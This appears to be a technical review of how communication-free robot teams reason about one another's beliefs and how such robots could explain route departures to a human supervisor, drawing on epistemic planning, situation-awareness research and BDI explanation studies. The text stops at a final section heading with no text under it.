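# How autonomous robot teams can explain departures from their plans to a human supervisor

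## Why a supervisor needs reasons when a robot leaves its route

Teams of autonomous robots search buildings, survey disaster sites and fly reconnaissance, often with one person or a small crew supervising them. The robots plan their own movements and revise those plans as they gather new information. When a revised plan sends a robot somewhere unexpected, the supervisor has to decide whether something has gone wrong. A short explanation of why the plan changed can be enough to answer that question. Research on producing these explanations draws on robotics, automated planning and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

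For example, three robots, blue, green and red, might be searching a damaged building for a fallen beam that takes all three to lift. Nobody knows where the beam is, and the robots cannot talk to one another. Blue finds it first and could wait, go on exploring or go for help. It predicts that green will come across the beam fairly soon on its present course and that red will take longer, so it leaves its planned route to fetch red. The supervisor, who oversees the team and can intervene but does not steer each robot, sees three dots moving on a map, and blue's appears to be going the wrong way.

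Reasoner and Bezzo (2026), in *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations*, simulated the robots' side of this case. The supervisor and the damaged building are additions to it, and so is the thin radio link that a supervisor would need in order to see positions, read a line of text and send a command. (With a better link blue could simply call red, and much of the puzzle would vanish.)

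The fetching looks odd from above. Blue cannot send red a message, so it drives to a point just inside red's sensor range, on the far side of red from the task. Red did not expect to meet anyone there, so it turns its search away from blue and toward the task. Meanwhile, green reaches the task on its own, infers that blue probably found it earlier and went for red, and stays put. A deviation is a robot's departure from the route, task or timing that an observer expected. Here, one discovery has produced three deviations: blue has left its route, red has changed direction and green has stopped exploring.

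Blue is working correctly when it leaves its route. In Reasoner and Bezzo's simulations, teams in which a robot chose to fetch a teammate finished an average of 169 seconds (20.8 per cent) sooner than teams whose robots only predicted one another's positions and searched elsewhere. A supervisor who ordered blue back to its route would lose that time, but could not tell this by watching blue alone. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, reserve "collaboration" for coordinated work on tasks that no single robot could do alone. When robots only divide up separate jobs, a supervisor can judge each one by its own progress, but blue's turn makes sense only to a supervisor who knows where red and green are and what information they have.

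### What the supervisor has to decide

Engineers describe a person in this position as "on the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanwashing* that the phrase usually means a human could intervene but need not. They distrust it because it doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can step in, or whether stepping in has any effect. In the three-robot case, the supervisor sees positions and planned routes, can stop or redirect any robot at any time, and approves nothing in advance.

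The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people on the loop should not be expected to catch an error before it happens, though they may be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. So the supervisor mostly judges actions that are already under way. They can leave blue's turn alone, query it or override it. Leaving it alone is a mistake if blue has a broken sensor. A query takes time and attention, and is useless unless blue can answer. An override sends blue back to search for something it has already found.

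People do not always choose well among these. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recorded run until they intervened, and the researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced users, and their help did not significantly change the area the robot covered compared with leaving it alone. Some novice interventions worsened the robot's performance, and in one tunnel the robot did better alone than with human help. Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices had the highest average, 7.0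 out of 10, against 6.8 for experienced users and 4.17 for intermediate users.

Most participants said they would rather have the robot ask for help than spot the trouble themselves. Nobody received an explanation, so the study did not test whether reasons would have improved the decisions. It also used one robot rather than a team, and the experienced group had only five members. Still, the results suggest that it is hard to tell from a robot's movements alone when it needs correcting.

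*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot teams, cites work by Wong and Seet in which supervising more robots raised workload and could reduce awareness of the situation, while greater automation could encourage complacency.

### What it is doing, why, and what it will do next

Human factors researchers would say the supervisor lacks full situation awareness. Endsley's definition, which the National Academies use, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how things will stand in the near future. A supervisor who sees blue turn has reached the first level. At the second, the supervisor understands that blue has found the task and is going to get red. At the third, the supervisor expects all three robots at the beam before long and can start arranging for whatever follows. A map that shows only the robots' positions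 supports the first level, and the supervisor has to guess the rest.

Airline pilots faced the same gap when automation spread through the cockpit. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions pilots asked about it, including what the system was doing, why it had done something and what it would do next. They found that surprises were most likely when three conditions occurred together: the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the person had an incomplete idea of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. A supervisor watching blue with only a map could easily face all three. Crews also tended to discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flew through the altitude at which it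 should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, match the three questions to Endsley's three levels. For blue they come out like this:

| Question | Level | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is blue doing? | Perception | Leaving its planned route and heading for red |
| Why? | Comprehension | It has found the task, and red would be the last to find it unaided |
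| What will it do next? | Projection | Turn red toward the task, then go back there itself |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A supervisor can know where blue is heading and still suspect a faulty compass, or know why blue left its route but not whether it will return afterwards or go on to fetch green as well.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers. It makes a related distinction between status information, which keeps a person aware without prescribing any action, and decision support, which informs a choice. Blue's position is status information, but the reason for its turn is closer to decision support because the supervisor has to choose whether to let the turn continue.

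Vehicles have begun to redirect one another outside the laboratory too. L3Harris (2026), an American defence contractor, announced on 16 July that it and the software company Shield AI had completed a flight test on a live range in which uncrewed aircraft detected and analysed electromagnetic threats. The aircraft could sense an unknown threat and share the data. Shield AI's Hivemind software, on board the Green Wolf aircraft, then re-routed the aircraft that followed through a safe operating zone, without human input. Like red, the following aircraft changed course because of something another machine had sensed, so a person watching only one of them might have found no cause for the turn nearby. The announcement is the company's own account of a demonstration, and it does not describe any explanation to the people overseeing the flight.

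### The cost of reporting everything

One remedy is to send the supervisor a re-planning report, which is a full account of the revised plan, including every robot's new route, tasks and schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that six robots have 30 waypoints each. The supervisor would have to reread 180 waypoints after every revision, or 900 over five revisions in one search. Yet only one belief (the task is here) and one intention (fetch red instead of exploring) changed in blue.

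A better display would highlight only the waypoints that moved, so the supervisor could see more quickly what blue is doing. It would still not show why, because the changed waypoints include neither the discovery nor red's predicted delay, and the supervisor would have to work out both from the shape of the route.

Sanneman and Shah, drawing on earlier human factors research, note that excessive or irrelevant information can confuse people and add needlessly to their workload. People also have to process more information to cope when trouble grows or events speed up, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. Any extra work that a machine imposes therefore tends to come when people have the least capacity for it. For example, a search team is likely to revise its plans most often when the building turns out to differ from the map, which is also when its supervisor has the most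 to attend to.

Someone checking whether two routes will collide or whether the batteries will last still needs the waypoints in the full report, which a one-line reason can't replace. The supervisor wondering about blue needs only enough of the reason to decide whether to wait, ask or intervene.

### Beliefs about other robots

To state which belief and intention changed, blue must keep some record of them, and much of that record concerns other robots. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) applies it to robots that exchange no messages, as the foundation of their "I know that you know that I know" reasoning. A robot's "belief" here is a stored estimate that its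 planner acts on, so the word does not imply that blue has an inner life.

A first-order belief is what one robot believes about another robot's position, knowledge or behaviour. For example, blue believes that red is still searching the far wing, has not found the task and will be slow to reach it. A second-order belief is what one robot believes another robot believes. For example, blue estimates that red believes blue is still somewhere along blue's original route. The fetch depends on that estimate, because red changes direction only if it meets blue where it did not expect to.

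Green instead uses such beliefs to infer what blue has done. When it reaches the task, it traces its estimates back to the moment when blue would have come within sensor range of the spot, and works out what blue would have chosen given what blue then believed about the other two robots. Green concludes that blue went for red, so green waits. Reasoner and Bezzo call a belief of this kind "third-order" when it concerns a third robot, as in what green believes that blue believes about red. By depth of nesting it is still second-order, because it is one belief inside another.

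The same scheme can include the supervisor, who believes that blue is exploring while blue's own record has it fetching red. If blue keeps a second-order belief, an estimate of what the supervisor believes about it, it can detect this difference and recognize that an explanation is due. The estimate also affects what the explanation should contain, since a supervisor who already knows that blue has found the task needs to hear only about red. Reasoner and Bezzo's robots keep such estimates only about one another, and the researchers leave human-robot settings to future work.

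### From the planner to the supervisor

A useful message from blue might read: "Found the task. Fetching red, which would otherwise arrive last." Producing and checking such a message takes five steps. First, the robot has to model the team by estimating what each member knows and will do. Second, it has to extract a reason by picking out the few estimates that determined its decision. Third, it has to fit that reason to what the supervisor already believes. Fourth, it has to deliver the message at a length and time the supervisor can use. Fifth, someone has to check whether the stated factors really produced the turn and whether the supervisor understood them.

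Success at one step is weak evidence about the next. Reasoner and Bezzo's time savings show only the first step, that robots can act usefully on estimates of one another. They don't show whether anyone could turn those estimates into a sentence that helps a person. Most systems that model teammates exist for coordination, and most experiments on explanation use other kinds of planners, so the evidence for the later steps comes largely from machines unlike blue. Errors, however, carry forward easily. If blue is wrong about where red is, it can make a wasted trip and still send a brief, well-timed and truthful explanation of it.

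## How robots model what their teammates know and intend

Reasoner and Bezzo's planner builds blue's record of its teammates from a logic of knowledge, a set of predicted tracks and a search over a few behaviours.

### A logic of who knows what

The planner uses dynamic epistemic logic, a formal account of how knowledge and belief change when something happens. The logic represents uncertainty with possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. For every agent, the model lists the worlds that agent cannot rule out, and the agent knows a fact if it holds in all of them. Blue knows that red knows a fact if red knows it in every world on blue's list.

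*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) describes how such a model changes when an action occurs. An action consists of one or more events, each with preconditions (when it can happen) and postconditions (what it changes). The update pairs every world with every event that could happen there. An agent confuses two of the resulting pairs only if it can distinguish neither their worlds nor their events.

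Suppose that at the start all three robots know nobody has found the beam, so there is only one world. Then either blue finds the beam or nothing happens, and blue can tell which but red cannot. The update produces two worlds. If blue has found the beam, it knows this, while red considers both worlds possible. Without exchanging any message, blue also gains the second-order belief that red does not know, because in the only world blue considers possible, red can't rule out the other one.

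Epistemic planning searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of knowledge to a desired one. The full set of possible worlds soon becomes too large for a moving robot to handle, so Reasoner and Bezzo replace it with something much smaller.

### What each robot stores

Each robot stores its own position and heading, an epistemic state and a behaviour state. The epistemic state is a list with one entry per robot, set to 1 if that robot has found the task and 0 if not. Just after its discovery, blue's list for blue, green and red reads (1, 0, 0). The behaviour state holds blue's guess at what everyone is doing, from a menu of four behaviours:

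- explore
- complete the task, which means going to it or waiting there for others
- fetch a particular teammate
- modified explore, a temporary change of search direction after an unexpected meeting

The robot also stores "particles", which are predicted tracks. Each is a series of future positions and headings that assumes a certain behaviour. Blue keeps a first-order track of where it thinks red will go, and a second-order track of where it thinks red expects blue to be. Reasoner and Bezzo call the second kind an "empathy" particle. Their third-order tracks represent, for example, where blue thinks red expects green to be.

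Blue can predict red's movements because every robot explores by the same rule. Each robot averages the directions to its teammates' estimated positions, then heads for the frontier cell (an explored cell bordering an unexplored one) whose direction is closest to the opposite of that average. Blue can apply this rule from red's position, using its estimate of the map red has built so far. The prediction relies on red running the same software and on blue having a correct model of how red drives.

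### When a teammate is not where it should be

Red checks its predictions whenever it sees another robot. It computes a residual, which is simply the distance between where it expected the teammate and where the teammate is:

λ = ‖predicted position − observed position‖

If the red robot expected the blue robot at one end of a corridor but meets it 12 metres away, the residual is 12 metres. If the residual exceeds a preset threshold, red changes its search direction to move away from blue. It also revises its estimate of what blue knows, assuming that a robot far from its predicted path has probably learned something.

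Reasoner and Bezzo list seven kinds of event that count as evidence for a robot: seeing a teammate unexpectedly, seeing one where expected, failing to see one where expected, finding the task, predicting that a teammate has found it, succeeding at an intercept, and failing at one.

Each robot holds a probability for every combination of who has found the task, which makes eight combinations for three robots. The arithmetic is easier to follow for blue alone. Suppose red gives a probability of 0.2 that blue has found the task. Suppose also that red would see blue off its route with probability 0.7 if blue had found the task, and 0.1 if it had not. After such a sighting, Bayes' rule gives:

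(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64

The answer depends heavily on how often blue strays for other reasons. In a building full of rubble, blue might be off its route with probability 0.4 even when it has found nothing. The same sighting would then raise red's estimate only to 0.14 / 0.46, or about 0.30.

These figures are illustrative, and Reasoner and Bezzo use a simpler rule. As printed, it multiplies the probability of each combination in which blue has found the task by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller for contrary evidence than for supporting evidence. The other probabilities stay the same before all of them are rescaled to sum to one. With a factor of 0.9, supporting evidence would lower a probability of 0.2 to about 0.18, even after rescaling. Reasoner and Bezzo describe an increase, so the printed formula probably omits a step.

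After the update, the robot selects the most probable combination and plans as if it were true. In the example, red would assume blue had found the task, despite a 36 per cent chance that it had not. The plan does not record this chance, so an explanation that mentions only the selected belief would sound more certain than the evidence allows.

### Rewinding and choosing a behaviour

A robot that has reached the task can also "rewind", as green did to infer that blue had gone for red. It uses its stored track of the teammate to find when the teammate made its discovery, then reruns the decision it would have faced.

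The choice itself is a search over behaviours. For each option, the planner estimates when every robot the task needs would arrive, and takes the latest arrival as the end of the mission. It then selects the option with the earliest end. The latest arrival matters because two robots cannot lift the beam while the third is still on its way. With invented times in seconds, blue's decision might look like this:

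| Blue's option | Green arrives | Red arrives | Blue is back | All present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the task | 60 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Fetch green | 50 | 300 | 70 | 300 |
| Fetch red | 60 | 150 | 160 | 160 |

Fetching green would bring it in sooner but gain nothing, since everyone would still be waiting for red. This comparison contains most of a short explanation for blue's turn, but Reasoner and Bezzo's robots use it only to choose their actions, not to explain them.

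Robots also rule out options that they think a teammate has already taken. In one four-robot simulation, green found the task first, fetched red and then set off for orange. Meanwhile, red came across the task, inferred that green would have fetched both red and orange, and went to fetch blue, the only robot left. The team finished in 529 seconds, 333 seconds sooner than the comparison team. Each robot had a sensible reason for its detour, but red's depended on two decisions by green that red had never been told about.

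### How one robot fetches another

To fetch red, blue considers one possible meeting point for each future moment on red's predicted track, on the far side of red from the task. It picks the earliest point it can reach, counting the time to travel and turn, with some slack for an indirect route.

If blue drives straight there, it can enter red's sensor range too early and from the wrong side, making red turn away from both blue and the task. Reasoner and Bezzo therefore use a controller based on model predictive path integral control, which generates many possible sequences of steering commands, simulates each one and keeps the one with the best score. The score penalises being on the wrong side of red while within its range, ending up far from the meeting point, and passing too close to obstacles.

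Once red has seen blue, blue predicts red's new track and checks whether that track should bring red to the task soon enough. If not, blue picks another meeting point and tries again. Even a supervisor who knows that blue is fetching red could therefore be puzzled when blue swings wide around red or approaches it twice.

### Forced and deliberate deviations

A robot may also depart from its route to avoid an obstacle, as orange did in the same four-robot simulation. Its teammates did not know about the obstacle and would expect orange to be further along. Orange used its second-order track to estimate where they expected it to be, and gradually returned there. The simulated robots normally drove at 1.0 metre per second but could reach 1.25 when catching up or fetching. Because orange had returned, green was able to intercept it 431 seconds into the run.

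Orange had to leave its expected position and then tried to make its teammates' beliefs about it true again, whereas blue leaves on purpose. The fetch works because red has a false belief about blue.

On the supervisor's map, both deviations first appear as a dot leaving a line. The planner's records distinguish them immediately, because orange's behaviour is still "explore" and blue's is "fetch red". Someone without those records would have to wait to see whether the robot comes back. Red also has trouble telling such deviations apart, because the residual measures only distance. If red met a teammate that was halfway around an obstacle, it could wrongly conclude that the teammate had found the task and change its own search.

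### What the trials measured

Reasoner and Bezzo ran 600 simulated trials, 100 for each combination of team size (two, three or four robots) and environment (empty, or with five square obstacles). They placed the task and the robots at random and ended each trial when every robot was within a metre of the task. They give the area as 150 m², but the robots' 20-metre sensor range would cover all of that, so the arena was presumably 150 metres on a side.

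The full method finished at least as fast as the comparison teams, which used only first-order beliefs, in 93.3 per cent of trials, and was slower in about 40. Many of the other trials were ties, because a robot that expects its teammates to arrive soon does not fetch anyone. The average saving of 169 seconds may leave out fetches that made things worse, because the caption of the chart it comes from describes the trials with a fetch as the improved ones.

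The comparison robots, as described, never fetched anyone, so the saving may come from fetching as well as from reasoning about nested beliefs. A fairer test of that reasoning would let first-order robots fetch too.

Reasoner and Bezzo also tested their method on wheeled robots in teams of two and three in a small laboratory arena. In one three-robot run, the team finished in 115 seconds, 42 per cent less than the 199 seconds taken with the comparison method. They report the reduction as 57.8 per cent, but that figure is the ratio of the two times. This single run shows that the method works on real robots, but it is weak evidence of how much time the method usually saves.

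No supervisor took part in these trials or in the related experiments by Bramblett and colleagues, which measured only how well robots coordinated.

### Moving so that teammates can read the movement

Unlike Reasoner and Bezzo's robots, which do not know where the task is, the robots in Bramblett and colleagues' 2025 work know where all the tasks are. They have to decide which robot does which task without exchanging messages, so each robot can only watch the others' movements and move in a way that makes its own choice clear.

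The method uses active inference, an idea from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. Bramblett and colleagues write it as:

F = H[q(G)] + D_KL[q(G) ‖ P]

Here q(G) is the probability the robot gives to each possible assignment of robots to tasks. H is entropy, which is high when the robot is unsure which assignment the team is following. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far those probabilities are from P, a distribution given what the robot has observed. The robot chooses how to move by comparing the expected free energy of its options. The entropy term leads it towards moves that will reduce uncertainty, and the divergence term towards moves that bring the team closer to the desired outcome.

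The probabilities come from evidence about where each robot seems to be heading. The evidence for a goal is exp(−h/η), where h might be a distance or an angle to the goal and η controls how quickly the evidence fades as h grows. The robot computes this evidence from its own viewpoint and from those it attributes to its teammates, then adds the results. It converts the totals into probabilities and multiplies them to score each full assignment. It then discards invalid assignments and rescales the remaining scores.

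For example, suppose two robots, blue and red, have to take separate tasks, A and B. Their movements so far suggest that blue is heading for A with probability 0.7 and red for B with probability 0.6. The assignment "blue to A, red to B" scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the reverse scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. These are the only two assignments allowed, so the first has probability 0.42 / 0.54, or 78 per cent. If blue now swings clearly toward A and raises its 0.7 to 0.9, the same calculation gives 93 per cent, and the entropy falls from about 0.76 to 0.36 bits. The swing may lengthen blue's path, but it makes the robots less likely to drive to the same place.

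Three wheeled robots behaved this way in a laboratory. They had to meet at one of two equally distant points and at first could not tell which. After a few measurements, they took exaggerated paths toward one of the points. Four robots also took exaggerated paths when each needed a separate task. A supervisor watching for inefficiency might flag these curved paths, even though there is no obstacle and no robot has discovered anything.

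Planning researchers call behaviour legible when an observer can infer its goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) treats this as a second-order problem, in which the robot tries to make the observer think the robot has a certain goal. The observer could be a person or a machine, but a curve legible to red isn't necessarily legible to the supervisor. Red measures distances and angles to known tasks, while the supervisor sees a map and may have different alternatives in mind.

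A robot's sensors also limit which teammates' viewpoints it can take. A robot that measures distances can work out the angles a teammate sees, but one that measures only angles cannot work out the distances a teammate measures. When it cannot, the method adds no evidence from that teammate's viewpoint.

Bramblett and colleagues compared their higher-order reasoning method with robots that reasoned only about themselves and with robots that used first-order reasoning. In one set of simulations, teams of two to five robots had to meet at one of several goals, with 50 trials for each combination of robots and goals. In another, teams of the same sizes had to spread out over separate goals. Higher-order reasoning succeeded more often in both, and its success rate held up better as teams grew. The researchers report these rates in charts, without exact figures in the text.

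In a third set, teams of two to eight robots had between 20 and 45 tasks to complete. Higher-order reasoning made little difference for two robots, but it significantly reduced duplicated work and total time for teams of four or more. Two robots have few ways to misread each other, so the extra reasoning prevents fewer misunderstandings.

The researchers also offer a proof that higher-order reasoning reduces the variance of a robot's beliefs. The proof assumes that errors from different viewpoints have a mean of zero and average out. However, a robot calculates its teammates' viewpoints from its own measurements, so one bad reading could skew them all in the same direction. The simulations therefore support the method better than the proof does.

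### Earlier robots that could talk at close range

The same laboratory at the University of Virginia began with an easier problem, in which robots could exchange messages whenever they were close together. In *Epistemic Prediction and Planning with Implicit Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams*, Bramblett, Gao and Bezzo (2023) gave each robot several possible tracks for itself and for each teammate, ordered from most to least likely. The simulations used three tracks, which moved at 2, 1 and 0.5 metres per second. If a fault left a robot unable to keep up with its first track, it switched to a slower one, because its teammates had already stored that track as a possibility.

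The researchers describe a case where one of three robots fails while out of contact. The failed robot knows that it has changed tracks and that the other two still believe it is on the old one. It therefore keeps using their false belief to reason about the team's meeting plan until they come within range of where it should have been and find it missing. All three can then move to the next track on the list and converge.

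In later versions, robots also travel to pass on news. In *Epistemic planning for multi-robot systems in communication-restricted environments* (2023), a robot that finds a task needing help drives to where it believes a teammate is and tells that teammate about the task, which the researchers call gossiping. When the number of tasks was unknown, these teams took on average 16 seconds longer than teams with perfect communication and 35 seconds less than a "flock" whose members always stayed within radio range. With only one task and two robots, the flock did better because both robots were already together when they found the task.

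*Epistemic Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Systems* (Bramblett and Bezzo, 2023) extended the approach to mixed teams of ground and aerial robots. A robot searching for a teammate checks the teammate's possible tracks in order of likelihood. With two faults per mission, these teams averaged 53 seconds, compared with 33 seconds with perfect communication and 179 seconds for the flock.

In *Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions*, Bramblett, Miloradović and colleagues (2024) built some of the checking into the original plan. Their planner rewards routes that bring robots within radio range of each other, and in the simulations it could make the mission up to 30 per cent longer to allow this. When a robot misses a meeting, its teammates redistribute the work and may send someone to look for it. Teams using this method did better than teams that finished their own tasks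 before going back for missing members, but the advantage shrank as teams grew, because meetings between all the robots became rarer.

These systems produce other deviations that a supervisor might question. One robot may cross another's area just to meet it, or follow a missing teammate's route in reverse. In the second case, the reason is that the teammate was absent ("green was not where I expected it"), which is even harder to see on a map than a discovery.

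### The cost of deeper nesting and larger teams

Reasoning about beliefs quickly becomes computationally hard. The basic question in epistemic planning is whether any sequence of the available actions will reach a given goal. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that this question is undecidable in general, even with only two agents. No program can answer it correctly for every problem, although a program may answer it for many. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proved that the question remains undecidable when actions change only beliefs and their preconditions contain no nested beliefs. If the preconditions of such actions refer only to plain facts, such as whether a door is open, a program can always find the answer.

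One remedy is to limit how deeply the planner may nest beliefs. Bolander and colleagues showed that this makes the problem solvable, but the worst-case running time can still grow as an exponential of an exponential at depth one. Each extra level adds another exponential, so depth two, which covers what blue believes red believes, has three. If the numbers of agents and basic facts are small and fixed, the running time grows manageably with the rest of the problem.

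Reasoner and Bezzo avoid the general problem altogether. Their robots consider one task, four behaviours and a fixed time horizon, and never nest beliefs more than two deep. Even so, the records grow with the team. By their definitions, a robot in a team of n keeps n(n − 1) predicted tracks and 2ⁿ combinations of who has found the task:

| Robots in team | Tracks kept by each robot | Combinations for one task |
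|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 56 | 256 |
| 12 | 132 | 4,096 |

The number of tracks grows fairly slowly, though another level of nesting would multiply it by roughly the size of the team. With one task, the number of combinations doubles with each added robot. It grows faster with more tasks, and three robots and five tasks already give 32,768 combinations. Reasoner and Bezzo tested at most four robots with one task and leave larger and more complex missions to future work.

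Assigning tasks has the same difficulty. With eight robots and 45 tasks, there are about 17 trillion ways to give each robot a task. In Bramblett and colleagues' 2025 method, the robots first agree on a shortlist of tasks and then consider only assignments within it. The gossiping robots of 2023 also had to decide who should carry news to whom. The formula in *Epistemic planning for multi-robot systems in communication-restricted environments* gives over a trillion possible solutions for just three robots and two tasks. The robots therefore settle for a workable solution rather than the best one, and must recompute it in full when new information arrives. The researchers suggest dividing large teams into smaller groups, but have not yet tested this.

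Deeper reasoning can also worsen coordination when teammates do not share it. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied software agents driven by large language models in a matrix game, two grid-navigation tasks and a cooperative cooking game. Agents coordinated worse when they reasoned about each other to different depths, because one would overestimate or underestimate the reasoning behind the other's moves. An agent that estimated its partner's depth from earlier rounds and matched it improved coordination. Reasoner and Bezzo's robots all run the same planner to the same depth, so their trials did not test adding a robot from another manufacturer to the team.

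## Turning a robot's beliefs and intentions into a stated reason

By the time blue turns away from its route, its planner holds all the information needed for a short explanation, along with a lot that isn't needed, such as a predicted track for every robot and the steering commands it tried and rejected. To extract a reason, a program has to find which belief changed, what event changed it, what intention blue adopted as a result and what effect blue expects on the mission.

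### Belief-desire-intention robots

Some robots store these items under separate labels, which makes the search much easier. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps symbolic records of its beliefs about the world, its goals (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues trace the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, finds plans that suit its beliefs and goals, commits to one and carries out the next step.

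Every step therefore has identifiable beliefs and goals behind it. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way of recovering them. The agent logs its mental states and actions, and when someone asks about an action, an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals from the log. Selection is the hard part because not every belief or goal helps the listener.

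Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, offer a rule for turning a robot's beliefs and intentions into a stated reason. Each of their household robot's plans has a trigger, a context condition (what the robot must believe for the plan to apply) and a body (a sequence of steps that may include smaller plans). Suppose someone asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The cups are on a nearby table, but the robot drives to the dishwasher first.

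The algorithm starts from that puzzling step and works upward through the larger plans it belongs to, collecting their context conditions. It then searches forward through the remaining steps for the first one that would change a collected condition, and leaves anything after that step out of the explanation. Here, opening the dishwasher would change the condition that its door is closed, so the robot can explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

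The printed formula collects conditions only from the plans above the current one, but the text also includes the current plan. The text is presumably right, because under the formula there would be no conditions to cite for a plan with nothing above it.

### Citing a goal or a belief

The stated reason for an action can be either a belief or a goal. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window because he believes someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is. Blue could likewise cite a belief ("red would reach the task last") or a goal ("I want the team to finish sooner").

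Goals are usually easier to guess than beliefs. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, draw on psychological work by Bertram Malle, who argues that people in a familiar setting tend to want similar things, whereas their beliefs vary more and are less evident from their behaviour. A supervisor can assume that blue wants to complete the mission, but not that it has found the beam.

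Kopecka and colleagues asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a domestic robot. Each person saw seven explanations of each type and rated them from 1 to 7 for usefulness, so a type could score between 7 and 49. Explanations that combined a goal with a belief had a median score of 42, followed by beliefs alone at 38, goals alone at 36 and restatements of the action at 20. Beliefs scored significantly higher than goals only after the researchers subtracted each person's score for the restatements, to account for how much that person liked explanations in general.

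Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate six kinds of explanation for unexpected actions in a kitchen, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

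Goals did far worse here than in the British survey, where they scored 36 out of 49, or about 5 out of 7 per explanation. This is probably because the surveys used different sorts of goal. Wang and colleagues used a high-level goal, which the user may well have set, while Kopecka and colleagues cited the aim behind each particular action. Blue's supervisor would find "I am fetching red" useful, unlike "I am completing the mission".

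A single belief or goal may also be too little explanation, according to a survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*. Participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", which express what the agent prefers when it has to choose between options. The overriding preference in blue's planner is for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. A supervisor who cares more about mapping the whole building might understand every fact in blue's message and still think the turn was a mistake, unless the message also mentions that preference.

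All three were surveys about an agent's behaviour, and a high rating for usefulness doesn't show that an explanation would help someone supervise a team.

Harbers and colleagues tried explanations in a team of one person and one BDI agent. The two had to find coloured blocks in a set of virtual rooms and deliver them in a given order, and could not see each other. The agent always reported what it saw and did. In one condition it also gave the goal of its action, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block".

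Sixteen people played under both conditions. They took about the same time with explanations (596 seconds on average) as without (593). With explanations, they reported a significantly better idea of what the agent was doing (6.1 out of 7, against 5.1 without), but they rated their understanding of the reasons for its behaviour about the same (5.9 against 5.7). Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been so simple that people could work out most of the reasons from the agent's actions.

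The agent's explanations also omitted a belief about its teammate, and such beliefs matter a great deal for robot teams. One of the agent's rules was to check the next room only if it believed that nobody else was already checking it, but its messages gave the goal of the search without mentioning this belief. If blue's explanation left out the same kind of belief, it would omit the main reason for the turn.

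### Tracing the reasoning

A robot can also answer a "why" question by reasoning over a dated record of what it observed and did. Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri demonstrate this in *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI* with a simulated robot that helps a retired woman called Mary. "Non-monotonic" means the robot can withdraw a conclusion when new information contradicts it. For instance, it may assume that a book is in the study, where books usually are, until it finds that book somewhere else.

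Mary asks for her cookbook, which she believes is in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box and eventually finds the book in the living room. When Mary asks why it went there, the program first lists the objects involved in her question and the robot's goal: the robot, the cookbook and all the rooms. It then works out what Mary believes about them and compares her beliefs with the robot's. At this stage, they conflict only over which room the book is in, so the program removes the bedroom from the list. It then retrieves the log entries that concern only the remaining objects.

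Three entries remain in the trace. In one, the book is moved to the living room at the start, and the other two are observations of where the book was. (The printed observations place it in the kitchen, which contradicts the story and is probably an error.) The robot explains that it found the book in the living room, possibly because it had been moved there. The robot never saw anyone move the book, and added that event to explain what it found. A trace can therefore mix observations with guesses, so the message has to keep the word "possibly".

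Jakubczak and colleagues give two worked examples of this kind and leave tests of its effect on people to future work.

A trace of inferences would be more useful than a plain log of events. In the ten seconds before blue turned, it might have passed a doorway, lost some battery charge and found the beam. A log lists these events in order but does not link any of them to the turn. A trace also records which entries the robot used to reach each conclusion.

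### Blue's message, clause by clause

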